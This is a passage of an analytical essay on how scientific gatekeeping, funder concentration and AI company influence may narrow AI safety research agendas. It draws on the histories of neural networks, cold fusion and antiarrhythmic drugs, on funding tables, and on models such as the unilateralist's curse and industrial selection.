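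Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output didn't fall. The growth came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their work generally didn't overturn what was already known.

Hardly any of the famous scientists had been in a position to turn newcomers away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median, and by about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of one with fewer.

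The colleagues who remained may have kept outsiders out more directly. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where few of the dead scientist's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where more had. Outsiders also entered less often where researchers worked on very similar topics or mostly wrote papers with each other. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one, because subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

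The newcomers shifted their work from other subfields without publishing more overall, so science as a whole may not have gained. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions and note that gatekeeping might even help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions.

### The minorities that were wrong

The story of neural networks is popular because the minority won. People rarely tell stories about dissenters who were rightly ignored, so a list of famous cases makes neglected ideas seem more promising than they are. This survivorship bias also affects the peptic ulcer case.

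Olazaran compares Minsky and Papert with a physicist who set out to destroy Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves. Both campaigns were hostile and deliberate. But Weber's results didn't hold up, and physicists first detected the waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments. Hostility from the majority is therefore poor evidence that a minority is right.

Cold fusion shows the cost of continuing a wrong programme. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the heat reliably, and the expected radiation was missing. By November a US government panel had advised against a special research programme. Utah nevertheless put up $5 million for an institute that closed in 1991, and Japan spent about $20 million before giving up in 1997. Google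 then paid about $10 million for a careful new attempt. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (2019) reported that the project had found no evidence of the effect but had developed better instruments and materials. The US government gave another $10 million to eight projects in 2023.

Together these programmes cost about $45 million over more than thirty years, under 3% of what the NIH was spending on amyloid-related projects in a single year. That figure leaves out private money and the decades people spent on the problem. Even so, a rich field can afford several such failures if one neglected programme in a generation succeeds.

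The harm can be far greater when people act on a minority's claims. In the Alzforum discussion under *The Bad Medicine of Doctored*, the Alzheimer's researcher Bart De Strooper recalls Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's government took such views seriously and withheld effective treatment for years. Laudan distinguishes pursuing a theory from accepting it. Paying a few chemists to look for cold fusion was pursuit, but South Africa accepted a theory that most experts had good reason to reject and based its health policy on it.

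Nobody knows how often neglected programmes turn out to be right. To find out, someone would have to list them before the results were in and then follow them all. Azoulay and colleagues come closer to this than the histories do, because they chose subfields where a prominent scientist had died, regardless of whether the work there later succeeded. But they counted papers and citations, which don't show whether the newcomers' ideas were right.

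### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety researchers, like Alzheimer's researchers, rely on substitutes for what they want to understand. Drugs that cleared amyloid improved memory in mice bred to develop plaques, but similar drugs failed in people for years. AI safety researchers use today's models as substitutes for future ones. Alzheimer's researchers could at least discover their mistake in a clinical trial. Critics of cold fusion could test its claims even faster by repeating the experiment and looking for heat and radiation.

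AI safety has no such test for future systems, so it is closer to quantum gravity. In both fields, senior researchers must decide whom to hire and fund without a decisive experiment. Physicists can wait for one, but safety researchers may not have time. Neural network research took nearly twenty years to recover after *Perceptrons*. At that pace, a safety agenda wrongly abandoned in 2026 would return in the mid-2040s, more than a decade after the median date that guests at the 2026 summit gave for AGI.

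The early deaths suggest that a field can discourage newcomers without anyone rejecting them. If deference to a few leaders has this effect in AI safety, a funder couldn't detect it by checking who sits on its panels. The comparison is loose because AI safety is much younger and smaller than American biomedicine, and its researchers can post criticism on a forum without an editor's approval. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to keep control more easily where research needs expensive equipment, and some safety research similarly needs access to unreleased models.

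Whether an agenda could survive a long period of neglect may also depend on the equipment it needs. Neural network researchers got through the 1970s partly by working in psychology and neuroscience, where they could make progress with theory and small simulations. Agent foundations researchers could probably do the same in mathematics or philosophy departments. Interpretability researchers who lost access to the most capable models could continue on smaller, openly available ones, but would have trouble checking whether their findings held for frontier models.

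## Who pays for AI safety research, and would more funders keep more agendas alive?

Few AI safety groups could fall back on another discipline, as neural network researchers did in the 1970s. Much AI safety work outside the AI companies depends on private donors. One organisation, Coefficient Giving, expects to give more in 2026 than the twelve other funders in the table below combined.

### Where the money comes from

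The table uses estimates from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is itself a small funder, and it runs a website where researchers post projects and donors choose which to support.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None; it owns a large stake in OpenAI |
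| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy people it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Private; not seeking donations |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15M | $40M | Several donors |
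| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Users of its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Small and medium donors |

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and he and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving advises. Tallinn co-founded Skype.

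Many of these numbers are best guesses and may be too high or too low. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Other money is missing, because the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants in its public database, which has large gaps. The database omits the $160 million that Coefficient Giving gave in July 2026 to Resolution, the non-profit founded on neglected bets, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on containing models that might be misaligned.

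The forecasts for 2026 are even less reliable. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down, and Manifund's own estimate in the summer was $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list. Some of that money may go to biosecurity, cybersecurity or the effects of AI on young people.

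The totals combine research with policy work, training programmes and events, so it is hard to tell which agendas get the money. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects. The table also leaves out whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Government programmes

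Governments pay for some research too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and the project had £27 million by February 2026. At the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, that is about $36 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

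The winners come from an unusually wide range of fields. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and a Stanford group wants to make the results of training more predictable. A forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the project's research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Academics with ideas like these might not have known that private AI safety funders existed.

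However, the Alignment Project hasn't become a steady source of money. Ministers announced a second round for summer 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, but expects to offer other academic grants.

Some of the other funders also back the project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF.

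In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge. It offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

### How concentrated the funding is

Trace, Manifund's database of grants, lists more than 800 funders, but most of them are small. That count makes the field's funding look more diverse than it is, because a funder that gives $10,000 counts as much as one that gives $1 billion.

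The effective number of funders accounts for how much each funder gives. It is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. If two funders each give half the money, it is 1/(0.5² + 0.5²), or 2. If one of them gives 90%, it falls to about 1.2, because the field then has little more variety than with a single funder.

The following results are calculated from Manifund's estimates. Astralis and the GTR fund have no figure for 2025, so the first two rows leave them out to compare the same set of funders.

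| Funders included | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, without Astralis and GTR | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2026, without Astralis and GTR | 57% | 2.7 |
| 2026, all thirteen funders | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, without Astralis, GTR and the OpenAI Foundation | 67% | 2.1 |

Funding is becoming less concentrated even though Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its giving. But as the last row shows, most of the improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which had given nothing to AI safety before 2026. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

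Several funders also rely on the same people's wealth. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and tentatively offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both sums to Coefficient Giving's total raises its 2026 share from 57% to 59% and lowers the effective number from 2.7 to 2.6. Tallinn also supports both SFF and Lightcone Commons. He and Schmidt Sciences joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in paying for an earlier fund of just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

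The effective number measures how the money is divided among funders, which isn't quite the same as how many chances a researcher has to get some. Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications all year, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The others mostly look for grantees themselves or invite proposals on subjects they have chosen. Coefficient Giving also runs open calls, including one for people who want to start new safety organisations. Still, researchers with an unfamiliar agenda will often have to wait for a funder to notice them.

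### How a large funder narrows a field without meaning to

Researchers who depend on a funder have a reason to guess what it likes. One adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He runs an advisory firm and a fund, so he could gain if donors spread their money more widely. But his account is plausible, and such guessing can narrow a field even when the guesses are wrong. If a group drops an idea because it expects a refusal, the funder never learns that anyone wanted to pursue it.

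Criticism may suffer in the same way. In 2021 two researchers published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous method. They had written 28 versions and asked more than 20 people to review it, about half of them because they were likely to disagree. The researchers later said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. Senior scholars had warned them privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared offending funders.

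The two researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether the fears were justified, and they gave no example of Open Philanthropy punishing a critic. Their account is better evidence of how researchers behaved than of what the funder would have done. It is hard to find out how common this fear is, because the people it affects most don't publish. A prominent member of the effective altruism movement replied to the two researchers by offering to help pay for more such criticism.

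Funders sometimes react to what researchers say in public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because the recipient had made public statements that it considered "contrary to the values of SFF". This doesn't mean SFF would react the same way to criticism of its own work, but a cautious researcher might still withhold such criticism.

A large funder's oversights can also leave gaps across the field. Coefficient Giving admitted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable models were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was "now playing catch-up". It was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of this work independently, but AISTOF is far smaller and could have filled only part of the gap.

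Good Ventures deliberately leaves some gaps by declining certain projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, such as those of conservative groups working on AI policy. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last projects Good Ventures pays for. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors with this claim, but it is also admitting that good work goes unfunded when the largest donor doesn't want to support it.

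The best evidence against the view that more funders would keep more agendas alive is Resolution, an organisation devoted to neglected work that received the dominant funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Ten medium-sized funders might have struggled to put together $160 million for such a risky plan.

One of the groups involved had other funders before Coefficient Giving. *Regranting in 2026* describes how Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who had each received a budget to give away through Manifund. This is a fundraising post for the scheme, so it features a success. But the case suggests that small and large funders can complement each other. Coefficient Giving's later grant was about a thousand times larger, but without the first grant there might have been no organisation for it to evaluate.

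### When a funder fails

The field has already lost a large funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund was one of the channels through which Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave money away. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety and other causes in 2022, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022).

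That November FTX collapsed, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's staff had resigned in an open letter, writing that there seemed to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Groups that had counted on the money all had to look for other funding at the same time, while Open Philanthropy was reconsidering its own strategy.

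Nobody has accused Coefficient Giving of anything similar, but its funding could still fall if a donor lost money or interest. If that funding disappeared in 2026, the ten other funders in the like-for-like comparison would have to more than double their planned giving to replace it. A researcher's agenda could end for reasons unrelated to its merits.

Having several funders limits this danger only if their wealth comes from different sources. SFF and Lightcone Commons use their own evaluators, so they might support an agenda that Coefficient Giving had rejected, but they would be less help if Moskovitz lost his fortune.

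### More funders help good and bad projects

The donor adviser who described the strategy meetings would prefer two organisations of Coefficient Giving's present size to a single one twice as big, because grantees could survive a refusal from one of them and each funder could correct the other's mistakes.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of backing an unpopular but sound agenda. If five funders decide independently, the agenda goes unfunded only when all five refuse, so its chance of support is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

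But the same reasoning applies to a harmful project. If each of five funders has a 5% chance of backing it by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). It arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take an action alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

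In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but the group still acts too often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person deciding alone will wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one wrongly acts is about 50%.

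The table extends the example with funders. In the last row, a project goes ahead only if at least two of the five funders want it.

| Funders | Sound agenda gets money | Harmful project gets money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 15 | 96% | 54% |
| 5, at least two must agree | 26% | 2% |

Going from one funder to five adds 47 percentage points to the sound agenda's chance and 18 to the harmful project's. If there are equally many projects of each kind, the change is worthwhile as long as a harmful project does less than about 2.7 times as much damage as a sound one does good. Going from five to fifteen adds 29 points for the sound agenda and 31 for the harmful project, so the harm then has to be slightly smaller than the good. The adviser is reassured by expecting fewer than fifteen large funders, but in the example fifteen is already worryingly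 many.

### How dangerous a bad grant is

Most bad research grants waste money and do little other damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that institutions often catch mistakes later. A chemist who finds a possible malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials test for them. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three categories.

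A mistaken grant for AI safety research can do limited harm or irreversible harm. If a funder supports work in agent foundations that produces a mistaken proof, other mathematicians can find the error, and the funder loses only the grant money. If a funder supports a project that publishes a way to make models much more capable, nobody can withdraw the knowledge. Funders could therefore act alone on projects where a mistake would do limited harm and consult each other about those that risk irreversible harm. They would sometimes disagree about which kind a project was, as people already do about the founding of Anthropic.

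History gives some reason not to be too cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who conceded in the 2016 version of their paper that a general rule of conformity might not have had good effects overall in the past. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. The essay also lists many pressures that already hold dissenters back, including being refused funding. A reader replied that history is becoming a poorer guide because technology increasingly allows one person to do something that nobody can undo.

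Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, set a higher bar for a project when more people are able to approve it, or leave the decision to one member of the group. Their example of the last is a deliberately silly rule that the tallest person decides. This rule removes the curse, which gives some support to having a single dominant funder. But they add that it offers no protection against the tallest person's own errors, which is the main complaint about depending on Coefficient Giving.

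In the example, requiring two of five funders to agree works better than relying on one. It raises a sound agenda's chance of funding from 20% to 26% and lowers a harmful project's from 5% to about 2%. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees already face a similar requirement for a different reason. They want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so they need at least one other supporter. Even the small grant that started Timaeus had four supporters.

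The rule removes most of the benefit a sound agenda gets from having five independent funders. It also delays projects, since a group has to convince two organisations before it can start. It makes most sense for expensive or potentially dangerous projects, and much less for paying one theorist's salary for a year.

### Funders who think alike

All of this assumes that funders judge independently. Suppose instead that all five follow the same opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise. The sound agenda's chance of support then falls from 67% to 44%, and the harmful project's from 23% to 14%. If they always follow the same opinion, the chances are 20% and 5%, the same as with one funder, even though the field would be paying to run five offices.

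AI safety funders have many opportunities to form the same opinions. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors and directs some of them to Longview and AISTOF. JueYan Zhang, who founded AISTOF, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, are both on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. The former head of that programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

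The Alignment Project has similar links. Its advisory board includes the chief executive of Redwood Research, a major grantee of Coefficient Giving, as well as a Google DeepMind scientist and a member of OpenAI's board. The board also includes academic computer scientists and a psychologist, so existing funders aren't the only ones represented.

Small staffs could make funders more dependent on each other's opinions. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working full-time on AI safety grants, slightly more than the other twelve funders combined. AISTOF expects to give away $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time person. One person can't examine every proposal in depth and has to rely on someone else's judgment, quite possibly that of the same experts other funders ask.

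The grants are harder to interpret. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's supporters. If the three reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement is good evidence that the group deserves the money, but they may have listened to the same people. Comparing the projects that each funder rejected would help show which happened, but databases such as Trace record only the grants funders made.

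Funders that share a donor can still hold different opinions. Lightcone Commons takes money from Moskovitz, but its fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose views of AI companies differ sharply from those common at Coefficient Giving. An agenda that one organisation dismisses has a reasonable chance of finding a supporter at the other. A neglected camp probably gains more from this difference of opinion than from another fund with a new donor and the usual advisers.

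New funders might not add much variety if they recruit from existing ones. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and a new foundation could easily fill its posts with people from Coefficient Giving. The field would then have more funders, but the same people would make the decisions, perhaps with less support from colleagues. Recruiting from other fields would bring in different judgement, though newcomers would need time to learn which AI safety proposals are plausible.

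Much of the new funding for AI safety may come from the AI industry. *We're building grantmaking.ai* expects billions of dollars to flow into the field, partly from employees of AI companies who can sell their shares. These donors could end the field's dependence on Moskovitz's fortune. But their wealth, like the OpenAI Foundation's, would depend on the success of the companies whose products safety researchers are supposed to examine.

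## Can AI companies steer the field towards research that suits them?

AI companies pay for some of the research on whether their own products are safe. People who worry about this usually suspect that the money changes what researchers conclude, but a company can also shift a field without changing anybody's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened in medicine and uses a model to explain it.

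### Honest researchers and a deadly drug

Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so cardiologists hoped that drugs which suppressed arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Morganroth and Winkle judged them by whether the arrhythmias stopped, which took days or weeks.

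Companies that made drugs for arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) chose to work with the researchers Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and chaired a conference the manufacturers had convened on how the US drug regulator should evaluate these drugs. Stopping arrhythmias became the default measure of whether a drug worked, even for researchers who took no company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

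Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. Morganroth held the same views before any company paid him, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Their model adapts Zollman's. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The true success rate is 50% without the drug and 45% with it, but scientists measure success in different ways, so each one's results centre on slightly different figures. Some measures make the drug look better, however many patients a scientist treats. Each scientist runs 50 to 100 trials per round and shares the results. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an established scientist, most often a productive one.

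The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method shows the drug working more than 48% of the time. Those scientists then produce more of the evidence that everyone sees and train more successors. If 19 established scientists average 75 trials each, a scientist with the average number has about a 5% chance of training the next newcomer. If the company funds 100 extra trials for her, her chance rises to about 11%.

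In the simulations, company funding made the community less likely to reach the right answer, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. Funding had no effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could not choose between them on that basis. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep several research agendas going, since a varied field gives companies more to choose from.

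Public money can make the problem worse. Suppose a public funder supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. Half of the scientists would qualify on their own, but 90% would qualify if the company paid for 20 extra trials. The funder would then reward the company's favourites a second time. Holman and Bruner found that the community did much better when the funder ignored company-funded trials.

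Unlike real scientists, the scientists in the model never criticise each other's methods. Criticism didn't prevent the heart-drug disaster, though. Researchers with other views attended the manufacturers' conference, but the organisers didn't put them on the stage.

AI safety also relies on quick substitutes for what people want to know. A company eager to release a model has a reason to prefer researchers who measure misbehaviour in tests over those who want to know how the model will behave after months of use. Both groups could be honest. Holman and Bruner's evidence comes from medicine, so whether AI companies choose researchers this way is an open question.

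### Reading everything and sharing nothing

A company can also gain by keeping its own results secret. In a model that Wu and O'Connor discuss, Jingyi Wu divided scientists into a group that shares its results with everyone and a group that reads those results but shares its own only internally, as companies often do. The open group has less evidence, so it spends longer testing both options, and the secretive group learns from those tests. Sometimes the secretive group finds the right answer while the open group stays with the wrong one.

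In one set of simulations, two groups of six scientists compared options that worked 50% and 49% of the time. When everyone shared results, each group found the better option in 58% of runs. When only one group shared, the secretive group found it in 63% of runs and the open group in 56%. When neither shared, each found it in 56%.

Secrecy probably harms AI safety more than Wu's simulations suggest. The open group lost only two percentage points, but its scientists could run the same experiments as the secretive ones. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments as an AI company when its model is unreleased.

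Wu and O'Connor want governments to make companies share their research, but they recognise that a company may stop funding the work if it can't keep the findings to itself. A delay before publication, or a patent, could protect the company's investment.

Delaying publication makes more sense for a new training method than for a warning. If a company discovers that a common safety test misses deceptive behaviour, other developers need to know immediately. Some findings, such as detailed instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, stay dangerous for a long time.

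A milder rule would make companies say which experiments they had run, even if they kept the results private. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a minimum and points to similar disclosures in medicine. The rule would help outsiders see how much research goes unpublished, but it couldn't reveal research that a company had decided not to do. For example, four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data about children using virtual reality. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

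### What companies can give or withhold

AI companies influence what the researchers they employ work on. Many people work on shaping models' outputs through training, partly because companies need this for their products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that company research teams have become closely integrated with product teams.

OpenAI helps fund the UK's Alignment Project, but the project's own selection process makes it harder for a company to favour convenient methods. Direct grants lack this protection. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. They see this as evidence of poor disclosure. The comparison is loose, because one person may write several papers with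 a grant or none. However, the researchers also found papers whose authors reported company funding but declared no competing interests.

**Access to models and computing power.** Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. Companies can also offer favoured researchers computing power that universities would struggle to buy. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. One per cent of that is $438 million, more than the $267 million that the US government spent on misinformation research grants during the four years of the Biden administration.

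Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. According to Strauss and colleagues, AI companies increasingly keep their findings internal.

AI company employees who give away money from their shares don't have to follow their employer's wishes, and some may fund its critics. But people who chose to work at an AI company probably find its approach to safety more plausible than outsiders do.

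A company can use any of these channels to support excellent research that draws attention elsewhere. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses this technique, in which accurate research misleads people about what matters. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Strauss and colleagues similarly complain that AI companies' risk disclosures focus on malicious users and include little about harm from ordinary commercial use. Proving that the research on malicious users is sound wouldn't answer this complaint, but critics would still have to show that the neglected harms deserve more attention.

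### How much safety research comes from companies

Strauss and colleagues counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 383 (33%) came from companies. But the study covered only five companies and six American universities, so 33% isn't the companies' share of the whole field. It also counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. For comparison, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found at least one industry author on 27.65% of papers about language processing. Fewer than a tenth of those papers had only industry authors.

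Companies' work attracts more attention than these counts suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies have a similar advantage across AI research, and more insular citation habits. Citation counts can't show whether such work is cited more because of the money behind it or because it is better.

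*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Academics may be regaining influence, or companies may be publishing less of what they know.

### Terms of access

When a company gives outside researchers access, its terms affect what they can find. Readers of the researchers' report need to know who chose them, what they could see and who could change or block the report.

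Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Two academics who already had ties to Meta led the outside team, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the journal's reviewers didn't know about them.

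Even honest researchers can make choices that suit a company. One experiment from the collaboration found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, but after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, that figure rose to 7.6%, and they reported no significant effect. Meta's researchers had earlier accepted anything below 10% when they reported benefits to users' well-being. The correction was good practice, but a company that is strict about harms and lenient about benefits will make its product look better than it is.

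An AI company that invited outsiders to investigate a security incident could similarly pick sympathetic experts, show them only some of the records or insist on approving the text. Even honest investigators can't make up for records they never saw, but publishing the terms they worked under helps readers judge how independent they were.

### The case for working with companies

AI companies have the systems that most need study, and they do much useful safety research. Anthropic, for instance, published its own interpretability test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the result made the model look worse. Bo and colleagues report that several interviewees doubted the neutrality of company research, but also stress the value of companies' deployment data and skilled researchers. One interviewee thought safety researchers were also prejudiced against traditional academia, assuming that little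 good work comes from it.

Company papers are also better documented on average. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* compared how often papers at five conferences included seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment. University papers included it more often until 2017, but papers with industry authors have generally done so since 2018. That makes the published work easier to check, though it doesn't show what the companies left out.

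Holman and Bruner's model gives sceptics a reason to take company jobs. If everyone who doubts a company refuses to work with it, the company ends up with agreeable researchers without having to select them. A sceptic who works there can argue for a harder test or object to a release.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation between academics and companies, but they warn that a company proposing research to an academic may already have done it, and may mainly want the credibility of a university's name. Before agreeing, the academic can ask whether the company will see the results first and whether it could then withdraw.

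### Capture or good judgement?

Capture by a company is hard to recognise because the company may favour a line of research that also deserves more effort.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while only universities still pay attention to bias. They blame commercial incentives. An oversight researcher could reply that companies are right to concentrate on alignment because it matters most. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. So either most of the neglect has a cause other than commercial incentives, or universities avoid these subjects because companies hold the data.

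A fairer test would be to give independent researchers the same access as the companies' own researchers and see whether they chose the same subjects. If they did, it would seem much more likely that the companies' priorities reflect good judgement.

Readers can also judge a change of direction by whether it followed from evidence that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind's turn towards pragmatic interpretability suits a company that wants useful results soon. But the team published the failed predictions behind its decision, so researchers elsewhere can repeat the experiments and disagree. A company would deserve more suspicion if it dropped a line of work without explanation just as that work began to produce embarrassing results.

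Industrial selection can happen without changing anyone's views, as it did with Morganroth, so asking whether company money changed a researcher's views would miss it. Comparing the people a company funded with those it turned down would reveal more. Outsiders can't make that comparison unless companies, or the bodies that distribute their money, publish at least the subjects and methods of rejected proposals.

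### Which remedies would help

Disclosing funding takes little effort, and other remedies depend on it. By itself it does little about industrial selection, because the researchers a company favours can declare their funding and still publish more than everyone else. A public funder could use these disclosures to identify and ignore company-funded work, as Holman and Bruner suggest, but in AI safety this would penalise many of the most experienced researchers. The funder could instead ask what resources each applicant had and judge how well they used them.

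**Guaranteed access** for researchers would deal more directly with companies' control over who studies their systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a basis for requiring platforms to share data with researchers, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is too early to judge the results. They want independent boards to decide who gets sensitive data, and secure facilities where researchers can use it without taking copies. Strauss and colleagues propose standard access to records of how deployed AI systems behave, and legal protection for companies whose records reveal problems.

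Records from deployed systems don't show a model's internals, which interpretability researchers need. Giving many people access to the internals would make theft more likely. Secure facilities could reduce this risk, but companies would still worry about delays and trade secrets.

**Public computing resources** would let university researchers run larger experiments without asking a company for help. They would be most useful for research on openly available models, since computing power doesn't give outsiders access to closed ones. The body allocating them would have to avoid rewarding researchers just because they had published the most with company support.

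**Limits on income from one source** would make it easier for a research group to keep going after a dispute with a company, but they would be less effective against industrial selection. Under a 30% cap, a company could still make its favoured groups 43% larger than they would otherwise be. In Holman and Bruner's model, giving 20 extra trials to a scientist who averages 75, an increase of only 27%, was enough to make the community less reliable. Preventing an increase that large would require a cap of about 20%. Even then, five companies with similar preferences could each give a group 10% of its income and together supply half.

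## How can a minority agenda keep its funding and its voice?

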